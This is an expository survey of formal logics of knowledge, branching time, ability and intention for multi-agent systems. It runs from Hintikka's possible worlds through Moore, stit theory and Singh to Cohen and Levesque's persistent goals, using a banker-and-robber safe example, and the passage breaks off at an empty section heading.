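# Logics of ability and intention for multi-agent systems

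## Knowledge, time and choice: the background

Logics of ability and intention are formal languages for describing several agents, human or artificial, who act in a shared environment. Herzig (2013), in *Logics for MAS*, summed up such a multi-agent system as agents with imperfect knowledge who perform actions to achieve goals. Each part of that description needs a separate vocabulary. "The burglar knows that the key is under the mat" describes his information. "The burglar can open the door" describes the actions available to him and what other people could do to stop him. "The burglar intends to open the door" describes what he has decided to do. None of these follows from the others. He may be able to open the door without knowing it, because the right key happens to be in his pocket, and he may intend something he cannot do.

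Logicians express each notion with modal operators, which are phrases such as "agent a knows that" that attach to a sentence to form a new one. Knowledge has the oldest and most settled logic, and the logics of ability and intention borrow most of its formal tools. Combining these logics has proved harder. In *Logics of knowledge and action*, Herzig (2015) surveyed attempts to combine knowledge with action and found problematic properties in every logic he classified. The difficulty is in representing how an agent's information limits what it can do, and how that limit changes when the agent learns what others intend.

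### Possible worlds

The modern formal study of knowledge began with the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) then supplied the interpretation that the field has relied on ever since, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). In this interpretation, besides the way things are, there are other ways they might be, called possible worlds or states. An agent's information rules out some of these worlds, and the agent knows whatever is true in all the worlds that remain.

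In *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of the textbook that brought the subject into computer science, Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1995) describe someone walking through sunny San Francisco with no news of the weather in London. San Francisco is sunny in every world compatible with the walker's information, while London is sunny in some of those worlds and rainy in others. So the walker knows that San Francisco is sunny but not whether London is. A reliable report of sunshine in London would add to the walker's knowledge by eliminating the worlds where London is rainy.

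The structures now in standard use are Kripke models, which consist of a set of states, a valuation that fixes which basic facts are true at each state, and a relation R_a between states for each agent a. On the usual reading, R_a links two states when a has the same information in both and so cannot tell them apart. R_a is then reflexive (every state is linked to itself), symmetric (links run both ways) and transitive (if s is linked to t and t to u, then s is linked to u). A relation with these three properties is called an equivalence relation, and it divides the states into separate cells. The agent can tell which cell it is in but not which state within the cell.

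A basic fact is true at a state if the valuation makes it so. "Not" and "and" (¬ and ∧) work as in ordinary logic, as do "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). The one new clause is for knowledge:

K_a φ is true at state s if and only if φ is true at every state t such that R_a links s to t.

"Indistinguishable" is a slightly loose word, as Fagin and his co-authors admit. The walker understands that a wet London differs from a dry one, but lacks the information to tell which is actual. Since K_a φ is itself true or false at each state, it can appear inside another knowledge formula. For example, K_b K_a p means that b knows that a knows p.

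### What S5 assumes about a knower

Some formulas come out true at every state of every model of this kind. Five principles, known together as S5, generate all of them.

| Principle | Form | Plain reading | What makes it hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | (K_a φ ∧ K_a(φ → ψ)) → K_a ψ | An agent knows the consequences of what it knows | Any relation |
| Generalisation | If φ is true at every state, so is K_a φ | An agent knows whatever holds throughout the model | Any relation |
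| Truth | K_a φ → φ | Whatever an agent knows is true | Reflexivity |
| Positive introspection | K_a φ → K_a K_a φ | An agent knows what it knows | Transitivity |
| Negative introspection | ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | An agent knows what it does not know | Symmetry and transitivity |

The truth principle has the shortest proof. The actual state is always among those the agent cannot rule out, so anything true in all of them is true in the actual one.

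Hintikka himself accepted positive introspection but rejected negative introspection. He took the alternatives to a situation to be those in which the agent knows at least as much as it does now. A situation in which the agent has learned something more is therefore an alternative to the present one, but the present one is not an alternative to it. This relation is not symmetric, so negative introspection fails. Timothy Williamson later argued against positive introspection because, in his view, knowledge gained by slightly inexact observation needs a margin for error. Computer scientists and economists mostly keep both principles, which fit well when an agent's information is simply what it can read off, such as the card in its hand or the contents of a register.

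Distribution and generalisation are harder to avoid, because they hold for any accessibility relation. Together they make every agent logically omniscient. van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, point out that an agent who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar must then know which day of the week 26 July 5018 will be, and that cryptography works only because real intruders are not logically omniscient. One reply is to read K_a as describing the information an agent has, as van Benthem does, without taking a position on knowledge proper. This removes most of the oddity, but an agent can act only on those consequences of its information that it manages to work out. A theory of ability built on S5 will therefore credit slow or forgetful agents with abilities they lack.

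Belief obeys most of the same principles but not the truth principle, since people believe falsehoods. Logicians usually replace the truth principle with a weaker one, that an agent does not believe a contradiction. In the model, the belief relation must link the actual state to some state, but not necessarily to itself.

Knowledge and belief become equivalent under four assumptions: knowing something entails believing it, knowledge satisfies negative introspection, beliefs are consistent, and, plausibly, an agent that believes φ also believes that it knows φ. Suppose an agent believes that it knows φ when it does not. By negative introspection, it knows that it does not know φ, so it also believes that it does not, which makes its beliefs inconsistent. An agent that believes it knows φ must therefore know φ. By the fourth assumption, any agent that believes φ believes that it knows φ, and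 so knows φ. Dropping any one of the assumptions prevents the equivalence.

In a 1969 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, Hintikka assumed that any propositional attitude, not just knowledge or belief, divides the possible worlds into those in accordance with it and those incompatible with it. Desire and intention can therefore be analysed in the same way, and the distribution principle then holds for them too.

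### What a group knows

With several agents there are several relations, and three ways of combining them matter for what follows. Let A be a set of agents.

- Everybody in A knows φ (E_A φ) when φ is true at every state that at least one member cannot rule out. The relation for E_A is the union of the members' relations.
- φ is common knowledge in A (C_A φ) when everybody knows φ, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. The relation is the transitive closure of that union: it links s to t whenever some chain of steps leads from s to t, each step following some member's relation.
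- φ is distributed knowledge in A (D_A φ) when φ is true at every state that no member can rule out. The relation is the intersection of the members' relations.

Common knowledge of a fact implies that everybody in the group knows it, which implies that any given member knows it, which implies distributed knowledge of it. None of the reverse implications holds, as a model from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with three states and two agents shows. The fact p is true at states 1 and 2 and false at state 3. Agent b cannot tell 1 from 2, and agent a cannot tell 2 from 3. Suppose p is "dinner is on". If dinner is on, b has sent a an e-mail about it but does not know whether the e-mail arrived. The e-mail arrived at state 1 and went astray at state 2. At state 3 there is no dinner and b sent nothing.

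At state 1 both agents know p, so everybody knows it. But p is not common knowledge, because b's uncertainty links state 1 to state 2, and a's links state 2 to state 3, where p is false. The fact "a knows p" is true at state 1 but false at state 2, so at state 1 b does not know it, and therefore not everybody knows it. It is still distributed knowledge, because a rules out state 2 and b rules out state 3, leaving only state 1 in the intersection. It is also common knowledge that b knows whether p is true, since this holds at all three states.

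A reply from a would not remove the uncertainty, because a could not be sure that b had read it, and the sender of each further acknowledgement would have the same doubt, so Van Ditmarsch and colleagues recommend using the telephone.

The muddy children puzzle, which Fagin and his co-authors work through in detail, shows how much depends on this. Three truthful and clever children can see one another's foreheads but not their own, and the first and third are muddy. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy. They all know this already, but before the announcement the first child thinks it possible that only the third is muddy, and in that case the third would think it possible that nobody is. The announcement makes the fact common knowledge. When the father asks whether anyone knows that their own forehead is muddy, all three answer no, which eliminates every state with exactly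 one muddy child. When he asks again, the two muddy children answer yes. Without the announcement, they would keep answering no however many times he asked. *Introduction and Overview*, the first chapter of the same textbook, recounts that the philosopher David Lewis made common knowledge the basis of social conventions such as stopping at a red light, and that the artificial intelligence researcher John McCarthy described it as what "any fool" knows.

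A common description of distributed knowledge, as what a group would know if its members talked to each other, is nearly right. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues construct a model in which two agents know exactly the same formulas, so neither seems to have anything to tell the other, but the intersection of their relations gives them distributed knowledge of a fact that neither knows.

### Branching time

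The discussion of knowledge so far concerns a single moment, but abilities and plans concern what comes next. Arthur Prior invented tense logic in the 1950s, largely to study determinism, foreknowledge and human freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* reports that time branches in two of his systems, so several futures are open at any moment. Computer scientists get the same branching structure from a machine by starting at a state and repeatedly following every possible transition, which unfolds the machine into a tree. A path is one infinite route through that tree.

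Four operators describe what happens along a path:

- X φ, "next": φ is true at the next state.
- G φ, "always": φ is true now and at every later state.
- F φ, "eventually": φ is true now or at some later state.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ is true now or at some later state, and φ is true at every state before that.

TU Graz's *Temporal Logic* (2023) describes these as properties of paths. To describe a state, we must also specify whether all the paths from it have the property or only some. Brno University of Technology's *Temporal Logics* uses the letters A and E for the two cases, but this report uses ∀ and ∃ to avoid a clash with the E of "everybody knows". ∀F φ means that φ will come about whatever happens, and ∃F φ means that it may. In computation tree logic (CTL), the best-known logic of this family, every temporal operator comes directly after one of these quantifiers.

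Claims about an endless future then reduce to claims about one step. *Supplement to Temporal Logic* (Goranko and Rumberg, 2020) lists the law that ∀G φ is true exactly when φ is true now and ∀G φ is true at every possible next state. Similarly, "φ until ψ" is true exactly when either ψ is true now, or φ is true now and "φ until ψ" is true at the next state.

### The banker, the robber and the safe

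One small model can illustrate most of the ideas that follow. Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, adapt it from an earlier example by Pierre-Yves Schobbens. A banker sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1. A robber, who cannot see the code, must then type a digit. The right digit opens the safe, and the wrong one locks him in the vault.

| State | Situation | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
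| start | The safe has no code yet | code 0 or code 1, as the banker chooses |
| code 0 | The code is 0 | open if the robber types 0, jail if he types 1 |
| code 1 | The code is 1 | open if the robber types 1, jail if he types 0 |
| open | The safe is open | nothing further changes |
| jail | The robber is locked in | nothing further changes |

The robber cannot tell code 0 from code 1, but he recognises each of the other three states when he is in it. The banker can tell all five states apart.

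Suppose the banker has chosen 0. In epistemic logic, writing r for the robber and b for the banker, K_r(code 0 ∨ code 1) is true because the robber knows that the code is one or the other. But K_r code 0 ∨ K_r code 1 is false because he does not know which. Hintikka made the same distinction between knowing that somebody murdered Dave and knowing who did. The robber also knows that the banker knows the code. It is common knowledge between them that the robber does not know it, and it is distributed knowledge between them that the code is 0, so the robber would learn the code if the banker shared what he knows.

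The temporal operators describe possible futures. At the start, ∀F(open ∨ jail) is true because in every future the safe eventually opens or the robber goes to jail. The formula ∃F open is also true because the safe opens in at least one future. Once the banker has set the code, the robber knows that the safe may open at the next step and that he may instead go to jail, so K_r(∃X open ∧ ∃X jail) is true.

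All of these formulas would keep their truth values if the robber had no keypad and a coin toss inside the lock chose the digit instead. The states, the transitions between them and the pair of states he cannot tell apart would all be the same, so no formula built only from knowledge and time can distinguish the two cases. The formula ∃X open means that the safe may open next, but does not specify who would open it. Expressing the difference requires a model that assigns actions to agents, and an operator for what an agent can bring about by a strategy, which is a rule that fixes the agent's action at every state.

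The formulas also do not express agents' aims. If we replace the robber with a safety inspector who wants to check that the door shuts on a wrong code, the formulas again stay the same. Nor can they express that the banker, at the start, intends to choose 0. A robber who learned of that intention, and could count on the banker to carry it out, would know the code before the banker set it.

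## The first logics of ability, 1975 to 2001

### Kenny's two objections

The simplest way to add ability to a modal logic is to treat "can" as another possibility operator. The formula ◇φ, read "φ is possible", is true at a state when φ is true at some state accessible from it. "John can swim" would then mean that John swims in at least one accessible state. Advances in modal logic had raised hopes of a single theory for all modal words in natural language, as Mandelkern (2024) recounts in *The existential theory and Kenny's challenges*.

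The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that ability does not fit this pattern. *Human abilities and dynamic modalities* (Kenny 1976) starts from a passage in which von Wright calls abilities and dispositions "dynamic modalities" and asks whether they obey the same formal rules as ordinary possibility. Kenny uses two examples to argue that they do not.

In one, a hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in his life. He did hit it, but he does not have the ability to hit it. If so, the following principle is false:

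φ → Can φ

In the other, someone faces a pack of cards lying face down. He can draw a card, and every card is red or black, so he can draw a card that is red or black. But he cannot draw a red card at will, and he cannot draw a black one at will either. This tells against a second principle:

Can(φ ∨ ψ) → (Can φ ∨ Can ψ)

A possibility operator satisfies the first principle only if every state is accessible from itself, so a logician could accommodate the darts example by dropping that assumption. The card example is harder to accommodate, because ◇(φ ∨ ψ) implies ◇φ ∨ ◇ψ for any accessibility relation. If ◇(φ ∨ ψ) is true, then φ ∨ ψ is true at some accessible state. Either φ or ψ is true at that state, so either ◇φ or ◇ψ is true. Kenny concluded that ability should not have a possible-worlds analysis at all.

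Whether the darts player could hit the bullseye depends on the sense of "can". The philosopher Alfred Mele holds that an agent who does something, even by accident, has a "simple ability" to do it at that time, but that the ability to do it intentionally requires more. *Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (2021) equates simple ability with the notion of ability in an earlier logic by Dag Elgesem, in which agents are able to bring about whatever they do bring about. In that sense, the player was able to hit the bullseye when he hit it. Kenny's objections concern the stronger sense, in which an agent can produce the result at will.

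### Some option, all outcomes

Mark Brown's *On the logic of ability* (1988) kept possible worlds but sorted them into groups. At each state an agent has several options, and each option has a set of outcomes, the states that might result from taking it. Ability then has this definition:

"Can φ" is true at a state if and only if the agent has an option there for which φ is true at every outcome.

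Brown defines an agent as able to bring about φ if φ is true in all the outcomes of some option open to the agent. Possibility requires only one state where φ is true, whereas necessity requires φ to be true at all of them. Necessity would be too strong for ability, since nobody could then be both able to raise an arm and able to keep it down.

To model the darts player, suppose that his only option in each round is to throw at the board, and that each throw may hit or miss the bullseye. Let φ be "his latest dart is in the bullseye". After the lucky throw, φ is true. But his only option may still result in a miss, so Can φ is false, and the first principle fails.

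In the card example, suppose the only option is to draw, and the possible outcomes are a red card and a black card. Every outcome is red or black, so Can(red ∨ black) is true. Can red is false because of the black outcome, and Can black is false because of the red one. The argument that worked for possibility relied on a single state where "red or black" was true, so that one of the two had to be true there. It fails for ability because an option can have many outcomes, with red true at some and black at others.

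Some familiar inferences remain valid. An agent that can bring about φ ∧ ψ can bring about φ and can bring about ψ. The converse fails. Once the banker has set the code to 0, the robber can open the safe and can get himself locked in, but he cannot do both. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, explains why the distribution principle, which holds for knowledge, also fails for ability in a later logic that applies the same definition to groups. The action that guarantees φ → ψ may differ from the action that guarantees φ. Wang also gives inability its own operator. An agent is unable to ensure φ when each of its options has at least one outcome where φ is false. This does not mean that the other agents can ensure that φ is false, because they may need a different countermove for each option.

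Brown's definition is strict because it requires an option that guarantees the result. A champion who hits the bullseye nine times in ten has no such option, so by this definition the champion is no more able to hit it than a beginner is. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) proposes a less demanding condition, on which John can swim across the river if there is some action practically available to him such that, if he tries to do it, he swims across.

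The card model also tacitly assumes that the order of the cards is open until someone draws. In a real pack the order is already fixed, so if the top card is red, the option "take the top card" has only red outcomes, and by Brown's definition the person can draw a red card after all. Likewise, when the code is 0, typing 0 has a single outcome, the open safe, so the robber counts as able to open it. But neither of them knows which option to take.

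### Knowing which action to take

Robert Moore, an artificial intelligence researcher at SRI International, had already built a theory around this kind of knowledge. Planning programs of the time were built on the assumption that an agent can achieve a goal whenever it is physically able to perform an action that would do so. In *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, Moore (1985) objected that anyone with normal hands can dial the combination of a safe, but it would be misleading to conclude that anyone can open the safe, since they may not know the combination.

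His main thesis was that the knowledge an action requires is knowledge of what action to take. *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, Croft and colleagues, 1985) illustrates this with a telephone call. Someone may know how to dial numbers, and know that calling Smith means dialling Smith's number, without knowing whether that action is dialling 221-1111 or 221-1112.

Moore's models have the usual relation for knowledge and another that links each state to the state that would result from an event. RES(E, φ) means that event E can happen and that φ would be true afterwards. An event has at most one result in any given state. Moore saw no practical difference between an event that is truly random and one whose fixed outcome nobody knows, so he treated all chance as ignorance of the actual state. DO(a, ACT) is the event of agent a performing the action ACT. The basic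 condition for ability is then:

Agent a can achieve φ by doing ACT if ∃x K_a(x = ACT ∧ RES(DO(a, ACT), φ)).

In words, there is an action x such that a knows that x is the action described as ACT and that doing x would make φ true. Because "there is an action" comes before "a knows", the same x must fit the description in every state that a cannot rule out. Moore therefore distinguishes descriptions such as "dialling the combination", which can refer to different actions in different states, from rigid designators, which refer to the same action in every state.

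His proof about the safe runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent knows that the combination is C. Then it is C in every state that the agent cannot rule out.
2. In each of those states, "dialling the combination" and "dialling C" name the same action.
3. It is common knowledge that dialling the right combination opens the safe, so in each of those states dialling C would open it.
4. The agent therefore knows of one particular action, dialling C, that it is the action of dialling the combination and that it would open the safe. The condition holds.

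The proof fails at the first step for the robber. "Typing the code" means typing 0 in one of the two states he cannot tell apart and 1 in the other. He knows that typing the code would open the safe, but he does not know which digit is the code.

For longer plans this condition asks too much, because the agent would have to know at the outset exactly what it will do at every step. A person who has the combination on a piece of paper can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling. Moore therefore added a second way of being able:

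Agent a can also achieve φ by doing ACT if there is a first step x such that a knows that doing x and then ACT′ is the same as doing ACT, and knows that after x it will be able to achieve φ by doing ACT′.

Suppose the robber finds a slip of paper and knows that the banker wrote the code on it. ACT is "read the slip and then type the code", x is reading the slip, and ACT′ is typing the code. Before reading, he considers two states possible, one where the code and the slip are both 0 and one where they are both 1. Reading changes neither the code nor the safe, but it lets him rule out every state where the slip differs from what he saw. If he saw a 0, the code is 0 in all remaining states, so he satisfies the basic condition for typing 0. If he saw a 1, he satisfies it for typing 1. He knows all this in advance, so he can open the safe now, even though he does not yet know which digit he will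 type. If he were unsure whether the number on the slip was the code, some states with a different code would remain after he read it, and he would still be unable to open the safe.

The second condition defines "can" in terms of itself. Michael Wooldridge's *Logical Foundations*, lecture slides for his textbook on multi-agent systems, summarizes the theory: an agent can achieve φ if there is an action that it knows will make φ true, or one that it knows will make "I can achieve φ" true. Wooldridge avoids the circularity by treating the definition as a fixed point. The set of states where the agent can achieve φ starts with those where one known action achieves it. The set then grows to include states where a known action leads to a state already in the set, until there are no more to add.

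Moore's logic of knowledge is a little weaker than S5. It keeps positive introspection, which agents need for plans of several steps. An agent that knows one fact and is about to find out another must be able to work out that it will then know both. Moore rejected negative introspection because someone who mistakenly believes p does not know p, and probably does not know that he does not know it. He also assumed that agents draw every valid inference from what they know, and compared this to ignoring friction in physics. Wooldridge counts the resulting logical omniscience and the cumbersome translation of modal formulas into first-order logic among the theory's faults. He still considers the theory probably the first serious attempt to apply mathematical logic to rational agency.

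Moore's theory is less suited to several agents. The current state and one agent's action determine the result, so the theory cannot represent what another agent does at the same moment.

### Seeing to it that

Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu, later joined by John Horty, gave simultaneous choice a central place in stit theory, named after the phrase "sees to it that". They developed it in articles from 1988 onwards and in two books published in 2001. van Benthem and Pacuit (2012), in *Connecting Logics of Choice and Change*, set out its basic structure:

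- Moments form a branching tree, and a history is one complete path through it.
- For each agent and each moment, the histories passing through that moment fall into separate choice cells. The agent's choice selects a cell but not a particular history within it.
- Agents are independent. If we take one cell for each agent, in any combination, those cells have at least one history in common, so no agent's choice can take away an option that another agent has at the same moment.

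What an agent is doing may depend on which future unfolds, so formulas are true or false at a moment m on a history h. The two main operators work as follows:

- □φ ("φ is settled") is true at m on h if φ is true at m on every history through m.
- [i stit]φ ("i sees to it that φ") is true at m on h if φ is true at m on every history in the same choice cell of i as h.

This distinguishes a robber who types a digit from a lock that picks one by tossing a coin, which knowledge and time alone could not do. Once the code is set, there are two histories, one where the safe opens and one where the robber goes to jail. They are in separate cells if the robber has a keypad, and in the same cell if the lock tosses a coin. Van Benthem and Pacuit use a similar pair of models to argue that stit's key idea is control, meaning how far an agent's choice determines what happens.

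Now let the banker set the code and the robber type a digit at the same moment. There are four histories:

| | Robber types 0 | Robber types 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Banker sets 0** | open | jail |
| **Banker sets 1** | jail | open |

The rows are the banker's choice cells and the columns are the robber's. Every row crosses every column, as independence requires. If both choose 0, the safe opens, but neither sees to it that the safe opens, because the banker's row and the robber's column each contain a history that ends in jail.

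Van Benthem and Pacuit show that, given independence, one agent sees to it that another agent sees to it that φ only when φ is settled anyway. In the table, starting from any history, a move within its column followed by a move within a row can reach all four histories, so φ would have to be true on all four.

In this framework, an agent i is able to do something if i possibly sees to it, written ◇[i stit]φ, where ◇ means "on some history through this moment". Khaitovich (2022), in *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic*, calls this causal ability and shows that it amounts to Brown's definition. On a given history, i sees to it that φ when φ is true throughout the cell containing that history. Since every cell contains at least one history, ◇[i stit]φ is true exactly when some cell contains only histories on which φ is true. Stit cells never overlap,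 while Brown's sets of outcomes may, but Khaitovich proves that formulas about ability alone cannot single out the models without overlap.

Kenny's conclusion was therefore too strong. Both □ and [i stit] are ordinary S5 operators with a possible-worlds analysis, and together they express an ability that satisfies neither of the principles he rejected. It does satisfy the related principle that if an agent sees to it that φ, then it is able to see to it that φ. The lucky darts player is not a counterexample because his hit and his possible misses belong to the same cell, so he never saw to it that the dart hit the bullseye.

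By the basic truth clause, every agent sees to it that two and two make four, because this is true on every history. Horty and Belnap's 1995 paper *The deliberative stit* excludes such cases by also requiring that φ be false on some history through the moment. An agent then sees only to things that might have turned out otherwise.

Kenny was probably not asking about control, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* opens with examples such as walking, composing a symphony and hitting a Major League fastball. These are general skills, and a batter keeps his when he is asleep or has no bat. None of his choice cells then guarantees a hit, so he lacks the ability in the stit sense. Conversely, a robber who happens to type the right digit after the banker has set the code does see to it that the safe opens, without any skill or knowledge. Stit theorists can reply that they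 set out to describe control at a moment, which is often the more useful notion for questions about who could have prevented a result. A logic of skill would need to cover more than one moment. *Tracking and managing deemed abilities* moves in this direction by letting successes and failures over time confirm or disconfirm an ability. Others have added to stit what the lucky robber lacks, including intention and knowledge. *Using STIT theory to talk about strategies* covers the work on knowledge.

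Control also has aspects that Brown's definition misses. In *Inquisitive Action Logic*, Ciardelli (2026) imagines Alice moulding a clay cat, dog or cow while Bob, without looking, chooses whether to paint it red, blue or green. In Brown's sense, Alice can force the animal to be a cat. It is also natural to say that she determines its shape, but "its shape" is not a statement that could be true or false. Ciardelli treats it as the question "what is the shape?" An agent determines the answer to a question if the answer varies across the possible outcomes but is the same in all the outcomes that remain once we fix the agent's action. Each of Alice's actions leaves three outcomes with the same shape and different colours, so she determines the shape but not the colour, for which Bob is responsible.

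Alice can force a result if she has one suitable action, but whether she determines something depends on all her actions. In the four-history table, neither the banker nor the robber determines whether the safe opens. If the banker sets the code first, the robber determines whether the safe opens, whether or not he knows the code. Ciardelli's logic can also express that an agent can force one thing without ruling out another. For example, Alice can make sure that the animal is a cat while leaving it possible that it will be red.

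### Ability over many steps

Brown's definition and basic stit concern a single choice, but Munindar Singh wanted a theory for agents such as robots, which must keep acting while the world changes. In Singh (1994), *Know-How*, he objected that earlier theories, including Moore's, reduced knowing how to knowing facts about plans. Those theories also suited a world that changes only when the agent acts, whereas in Singh's models other agents act and events occur at the same time.

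Singh first defines ability without reference to knowledge, using trees of actions. A tree consists of a first action and a set of smaller trees, one of which the agent picks when the first action is over. An agent can achieve p by a tree if every outcome of the first action either brings about p or leaves the agent with a smaller tree that will achieve it. For example, a sailor heads for the equator and then adjusts the sails according to the wind. He can reach his destination if some setting of the sails will take him there, whatever the wind at the equator. Such a tree is a strategy because it specifies what the agent does next in each situation that may arise.

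By this definition, anyone who can dial every possible combination is able to open the safe, because the right combination is among them. For know-how, Singh requires knowledge at each step. The agent must know that the first action is available and that it will know how to continue afterwards. It must also know when it has achieved p, since otherwise it may go on acting. The robber who cannot see the code therefore has the ability to open the safe but does not know how to.

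Singh's definition of ability has the odd result that everyone is able to make Halley's comet return if it will return whatever anyone does. He therefore defines "proper ability", which excludes whatever is inevitable, much as deliberative stit does. But an agent with the proper ability to open a safe may then lack the proper ability to bring about a consequence of opening it, because that consequence was going to happen anyway. Singh keeps both notions, since ability is easier to reason with and proper ability is closer to ordinary speech.

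Singh also lets designers describe behaviour with short programs built from instructions such as "achieve q", "if", "while" and "then". An agent can follow an "if" instruction only if it knows at that point whether the condition is true. He proves that an agent can achieve, and knows how to achieve, the same things with these programs as with trees of basic actions. The programs are useful because they let a designer work out a complex ability from simpler ones.

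Singh holds that know-how matters even when we only want to explain what an agent does. A man who walks through the rain with his umbrella closed may not know how to open it. If we ignored know-how, we might wrongly conclude that he does not believe it is raining or that he intends to get wet.

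## Logics of intention for a single agent, 1987 to 1998

### Bratman's account of intention

A logic of intention has to distinguish intending something from expecting it, since Singh's man with the closed umbrella may well expect to get wet without intending to. It also has to explain what intending something adds to wanting it. Most philosophers had held that an intention is just some combination of desires and beliefs. The philosopher Michael Bratman rejected this reduction, first in articles such as *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) and then in the book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which develops a full theory of intentions as elements of partial plans.

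People need plans because they have little time to deliberate at the moment of action, and because they have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, illustrate the theory with someone who decides in autumn to visit Paris in spring. Her plan leaves the dates, the train and the hotel open, and she fills them in as the months go by. Meanwhile the intention plays three roles in her thinking:

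- It poses problems of means. She has to work out how to get to Paris and where to stay.
- It rules out conflicting options. She no longer considers spending the same week in Spain.
- It leads her to track her success. If the train she wanted is full, she notices and looks for another.

A desire need not play any of these roles. An agent can want to be in Paris and in Spain in the same week, and do nothing about either desire.

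Bratman's asymmetry thesis holds that it is irrational to intend to do something while believing that one will not do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing that one will. For example, someone may intend to stop at the chemist's on the way home while knowing that she is forgetful and may walk past. The notes *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* contrast Bratman's position with the stronger principle that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. Bratman required only that a rational agent's intentions fit together into a plan that is consistent with her beliefs. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, who extend the thesis to goals, describe its two halves as forbidding inconsistency and allowing incompleteness.

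### Cohen and Levesque: a goal that persists

Bratman's theory had no formal semantics until Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque supplied one, first briefly in *Intention = Choice + Commitment* (1987) and then in full in *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They defined intention in terms of belief, goals, time and action. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig find this surprising because Bratman had argued strongly against reducing intention to anything else.

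In their models each possible world is a single line of events running from the past into the future. An agent that is unsure what will happen considers several such lines possible. Four operators are primitive:

| Operator | True at a moment when |
|---|---|
| BEL φ | φ is true in every world the agent believes possible |
| GOAL φ | φ is true in every world the agent has chosen |
| HAPPENS a | action a happens next |
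| DONE a | action a has just happened |

The action a;b is a followed by b, and φ? is a test that takes no time and succeeds only if φ is true. Since a world has only one future, F φ ("eventually φ") and G φ ("always φ") need no quantifier over paths.

An assumption called realism connects the first two operators. It requires every world the agent chooses to be one it believes possible, so BEL φ implies GOAL φ. For example, someone who believes that the sun will rise tomorrow has chosen only worlds in which it rises. GOAL φ therefore means that φ holds in every world the agent has chosen, whether or not the agent wants φ.

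Commitment comes in with the persistent goal. Let LATER φ mean that φ is false now but will be true at some later time. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out the definition in three parts. An agent has a persistent goal of φ, written PGOAL φ, when

1. BEL ¬φ: it believes that φ is false now;
2. GOAL(LATER φ): φ comes true later in every world it has chosen;
3. before it gives up the goal in part 2, it will come to believe either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

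Cohen and Levesque called an agent with such a goal fanatically committed. They also allowed a milder commitment that depends on a condition q, which is the agent's reason for having the goal. The agent may then also drop the goal when it believes q is false. Meyer and his co-authors give the example of a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb the wall. When another student opens the door, he drops the plan, although he has not climbed the wall and could still do so.

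An intention to do a is a persistent goal to have done a knowingly:

INTEND a = PGOAL(DONE([BEL(HAPPENS a)]? ; a))

In words, the agent is committed to doing a immediately after believing that it is about to do a. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), which extends the theory to teams, strengthens this definition by requiring the agent to believe throughout the action that it is doing a.

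The definition of intending a result is longer, because an agent often has no exact plan yet. An agent intends φ if it has a persistent goal to have done some sequence of events e that led to φ, on two conditions. Just before e, the agent must have believed that it would do something leading to φ, and e must have led to φ in at least one of the worlds it had chosen. Suppose the robber believes he is about to open the safe by typing a digit, but he trips and hits the right key with his elbow. The safe opens, but the accident does not fulfil his intention, because he opened it with his finger in every world he had chosen.

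These definitions account for Bratman's three roles. The agent keeps the goal, so it still has a reason to look for means to achieve it. Its chosen worlds must be consistent, so it cannot take on a second goal incompatible with the first. If an attempt fails and the agent notices, part 3 prevents it from giving up while it still thinks success is possible.

### The dentist

The standard test case for a logic of intention is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this will hurt, but does not intend the pain. A logic has the side-effect problem if it implies that she intends the pain.

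In Cohen and Levesque's theory, the patient's goals include the pain. She believes that a filling always comes with pain, so "if filled, then pain" is true at every present and future moment of every world she believes possible. Her chosen worlds are all among these. In each chosen world the dentist fills the tooth at some moment, and she is in pain at that moment, so GOAL(F pain) holds. The same reasoning applies to any goal and any consequence the agent believes it to have, because realism makes everything the agent believes true in the chosen worlds.

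If she also believes that she is in no pain now, she satisfies parts 1 and 2 of the definition for pain, so only part 3 can rule it out as a persistent goal. Suppose she learns the day before the appointment that a new anaesthetic makes fillings painless. She keeps the goal of the filling but drops the goal of pain, although she is not in pain and does not think pain impossible. This violates part 3, so pain was never a persistent goal of hers.

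Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff objected that this solution relies on her changing her mind, so the problem remains if she always believes that fillings hurt. Yet Creel's list of inferences that fail for persistent goals includes this case. A persistent goal of φ, together with a permanent belief that φ always brings ψ, does not imply a persistent goal of ψ. The disagreement arises because part 3 of the definition depends on what actually happens later.

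If the patient never changes her mind about fillings but the only dentist she could see retires, she comes to believe that she will never get the filling. She may then drop that goal, and she drops the goal of pain with it. Pain is still possible, so again it was not a persistent goal. If instead the treatment goes ahead, and until then she is sure she is free of pain, her chosen worlds contain later pain at every moment before the filling. She stops having pain as a goal only when she believes that she is in pain. This satisfies part 3, so pain was a persistent goal all along. Oddly, then, whether she was committed to pain depends on whether the dentist retires. Creel's list is correct, since the inference can fail, but Rao and Georgeff are right about the ordinary case in which the patient gets the filling.

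An agent with a persistent goal also need not have a persistent goal of everything it logically implies. Having a tooth filled implies having a tooth, but if the agent already believes that she has one, she cannot have a persistent goal of having one. If two statements are logically equivalent, however, a persistent goal of one is a persistent goal of the other.

### Helmut Kohl on Mount Everest

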